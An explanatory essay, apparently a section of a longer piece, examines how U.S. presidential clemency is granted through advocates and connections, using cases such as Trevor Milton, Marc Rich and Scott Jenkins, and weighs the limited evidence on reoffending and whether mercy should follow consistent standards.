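Trevor Milton's pardon in March 2025 shows how the informal route can work. A jury had convicted Milton, the founder of an electric truck company, of defrauding investors. He gave at least $1.84 million to campaigns supporting Trump and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in 2024, and he met Trump. According to Taylor and colleagues, Trump told Milton by telephone that Kennedy had supported him, and that when they met, Trump had thought, "This man didn't do anything wrong."

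A parole board would want Milton to accept the verdict and show remorse. Trump, who believes prosecutors treated him unfairly, instead accepted Milton's claim that he had been treated unfairly too. After his pardon, Milton said that the government had "railroaded" him. Sam Mangel, a consultant who says he has worked for ten successful applicants, advises clients to tell a similar story. Applicants evidently adapt to what the decision-maker wants to hear.

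Taylor and colleagues identified 290 advocates who had helped 197 successful applicants. At least 110 were known allies of Trump. People familiar with the process said some intermediaries charged up to $2 million. Hiring registered lobbyists seemed to help less. Only two successful applicants had disclosed hiring one, while 26 other people spent nearly $1.9 million on lobbyists without success.

These figures don't show how much advocates improve an applicant's chances. The reporters started with people who had received clemency, so they couldn't tell how many applicants with equally well-connected friends failed. Some advocates may also choose strong cases that would have done well anyway.

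Influential friends mattered before Trump, too. In 2001, Bill Clinton pardoned Marc Rich, a billionaire commodities trader who had fled the country rather than face charges including tax evasion. Rich's associates had made donations and spoken up for him. A court later treated his lawyers' search for prominent supporters as lobbying, not legal work, according to Reed Smith's *Lawyering or lobbying for a presidential pardon* (2026).

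A former pardon attorney told Law360 that about 90% of applicants had no lawyer during the attorney's time in office, and that the office had designed the application form for people without one (*Former Pardon Atty Says Trump's Clemency Grants Hurt DOJ*).

### What happens after clemency?

Todd Haugh of Indiana University examined decades of federal data and found that people convicted of white-collar crimes were more likely than others to receive clemency, especially under Trump (Bantz, 2026, *Clemency Favors White Collar Offenders, New Study Shows*). Money and connections may explain this. The traditional criteria may also favour these offenders, because steady work and community service are easier for someone with savings and an education.

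Obama's 2014 clemency initiative invited petitions from federal prisoners. He granted 1,696 and denied about 12,000, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's Clemency Initiative*, so about 12% of decided petitions succeeded. *The Mercy Lottery*, by the Center on the Administration of Criminal Law, describes two projects that filed about 200 petitions and won 96, or about 48%. Their lawyers may have argued well, chosen strong cases or both. The centre called the initiative a lottery partly because officials never reviewed 7,881 petitions.

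Nobody seems to have published a thorough study of how often those 1,696 people reoffended. The closest evidence comes from a 2014 change to federal drug sentencing guidelines, which let judges shorten sentences people were already serving. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that about 28% of those released early were arrested again within three years, compared with about 31% of similar people who had served their full terms. Both figures include arrests for breaking the conditions of supervision. They suggest modest reductions in drug sentences don't increase reoffending. But judges made these reductions under set rules, so the results can't show how well presidents choose people for clemency.

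The only count of reoffending among the Capitol defendants is partisan. In August 2026, the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) reported that at least 97 of the nearly 1,600 defendants, about 6%, had been arrested for or convicted of new violent crimes. They had counted 33 in January, and such a fast rise may partly reflect more thorough searching. They also had no comparison group of similar people who were not pardoned.

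In one striking failure, a person whose fraud sentence Trump commuted in 2021 committed wire fraud 42 days later and then received a pardon as well, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Min (2026), a Democrat. Successes such as Chris Young's get less attention. Trump commuted Young's two life sentences for drug trafficking in January 2021. Young has since earned degrees in economics and public policy, and Trump pardoned him in December 2026. These two cases don't show how often clemency goes well.

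Studies of parole have followed thousands of people and compared officials' forecasts with what happened, but the clemency evidence includes no such study. Even the statistical study of the Pardon Attorney's office by RAND, a research organisation, examined how staff screened petitions and made recommendations, not how recipients later behaved.

### Should mercy have rules?

The best argument for open discretion is that legislators can't foresee every case. Many Americans received long sentences under harsh laws in the 1990s. Politicians later softened those laws, but often without helping people already in prison. A president can help them at once. Clemency could also free someone like Calvin Alexander, who was nearly blind and in a wheelchair but ineligible for parole under Louisiana's score rule.

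Officials can consider clemency even for people who haven't asked for it. John Moore, a Florida diver, was convicted of stealing fishing gear from a company that was catching sharks for research. He thought he was freeing the sharks from illegal capture. Two libertarian organisations publicised the case, a congressman raised it at a hearing, and a White House lawyer telephoned Moore's lawyer before Moore had requested a pardon.

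The objection is that equally deserving people may have nobody to bring them to the president's attention. Oyer puts the backlog at about 20,000 applications. Suppose 2,000 of those applicants deserve mercy and a president has time for only 200 cases. If he picked them at random, about 20 would be deserving. If advocates chose carefully and half their cases were deserving, he would find 100. But if advocates took whoever could pay, and those people were no more deserving than the rest, he would again find about 20, and applicants without money would have almost no chance.

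Scott Jenkins's case is an example of unequal treatment. A jury convicted Jenkins, a Virginia sheriff and outspoken Trump supporter, of taking more than $75,000 in bribes. Trump pardoned him in May 2025 as he prepared to start a ten-year sentence. Three people who admitted paying the bribes and cooperated with investigators received no clemency. Roger Stone, a political consultant whom Trump had also pardoned, had championed Jenkins. Stone said he took no money and did not support the other three because he found their testimony flawed. Still, under the traditional guidelines their guilty pleas should have counted in their favour.

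A state or president could limit favouritism without adopting a fixed test for clemency. Love recommends clear standards, applied consistently, and reasons for each grant. A president could still help someone whose case the standards did not cover, but would have to explain why that person deserved help and others in the same position did not. Officials can also write reasons afterwards to excuse a decision, so giving reasons would protect applicants best if officials reviewed every petition, including those from people with no advocate.
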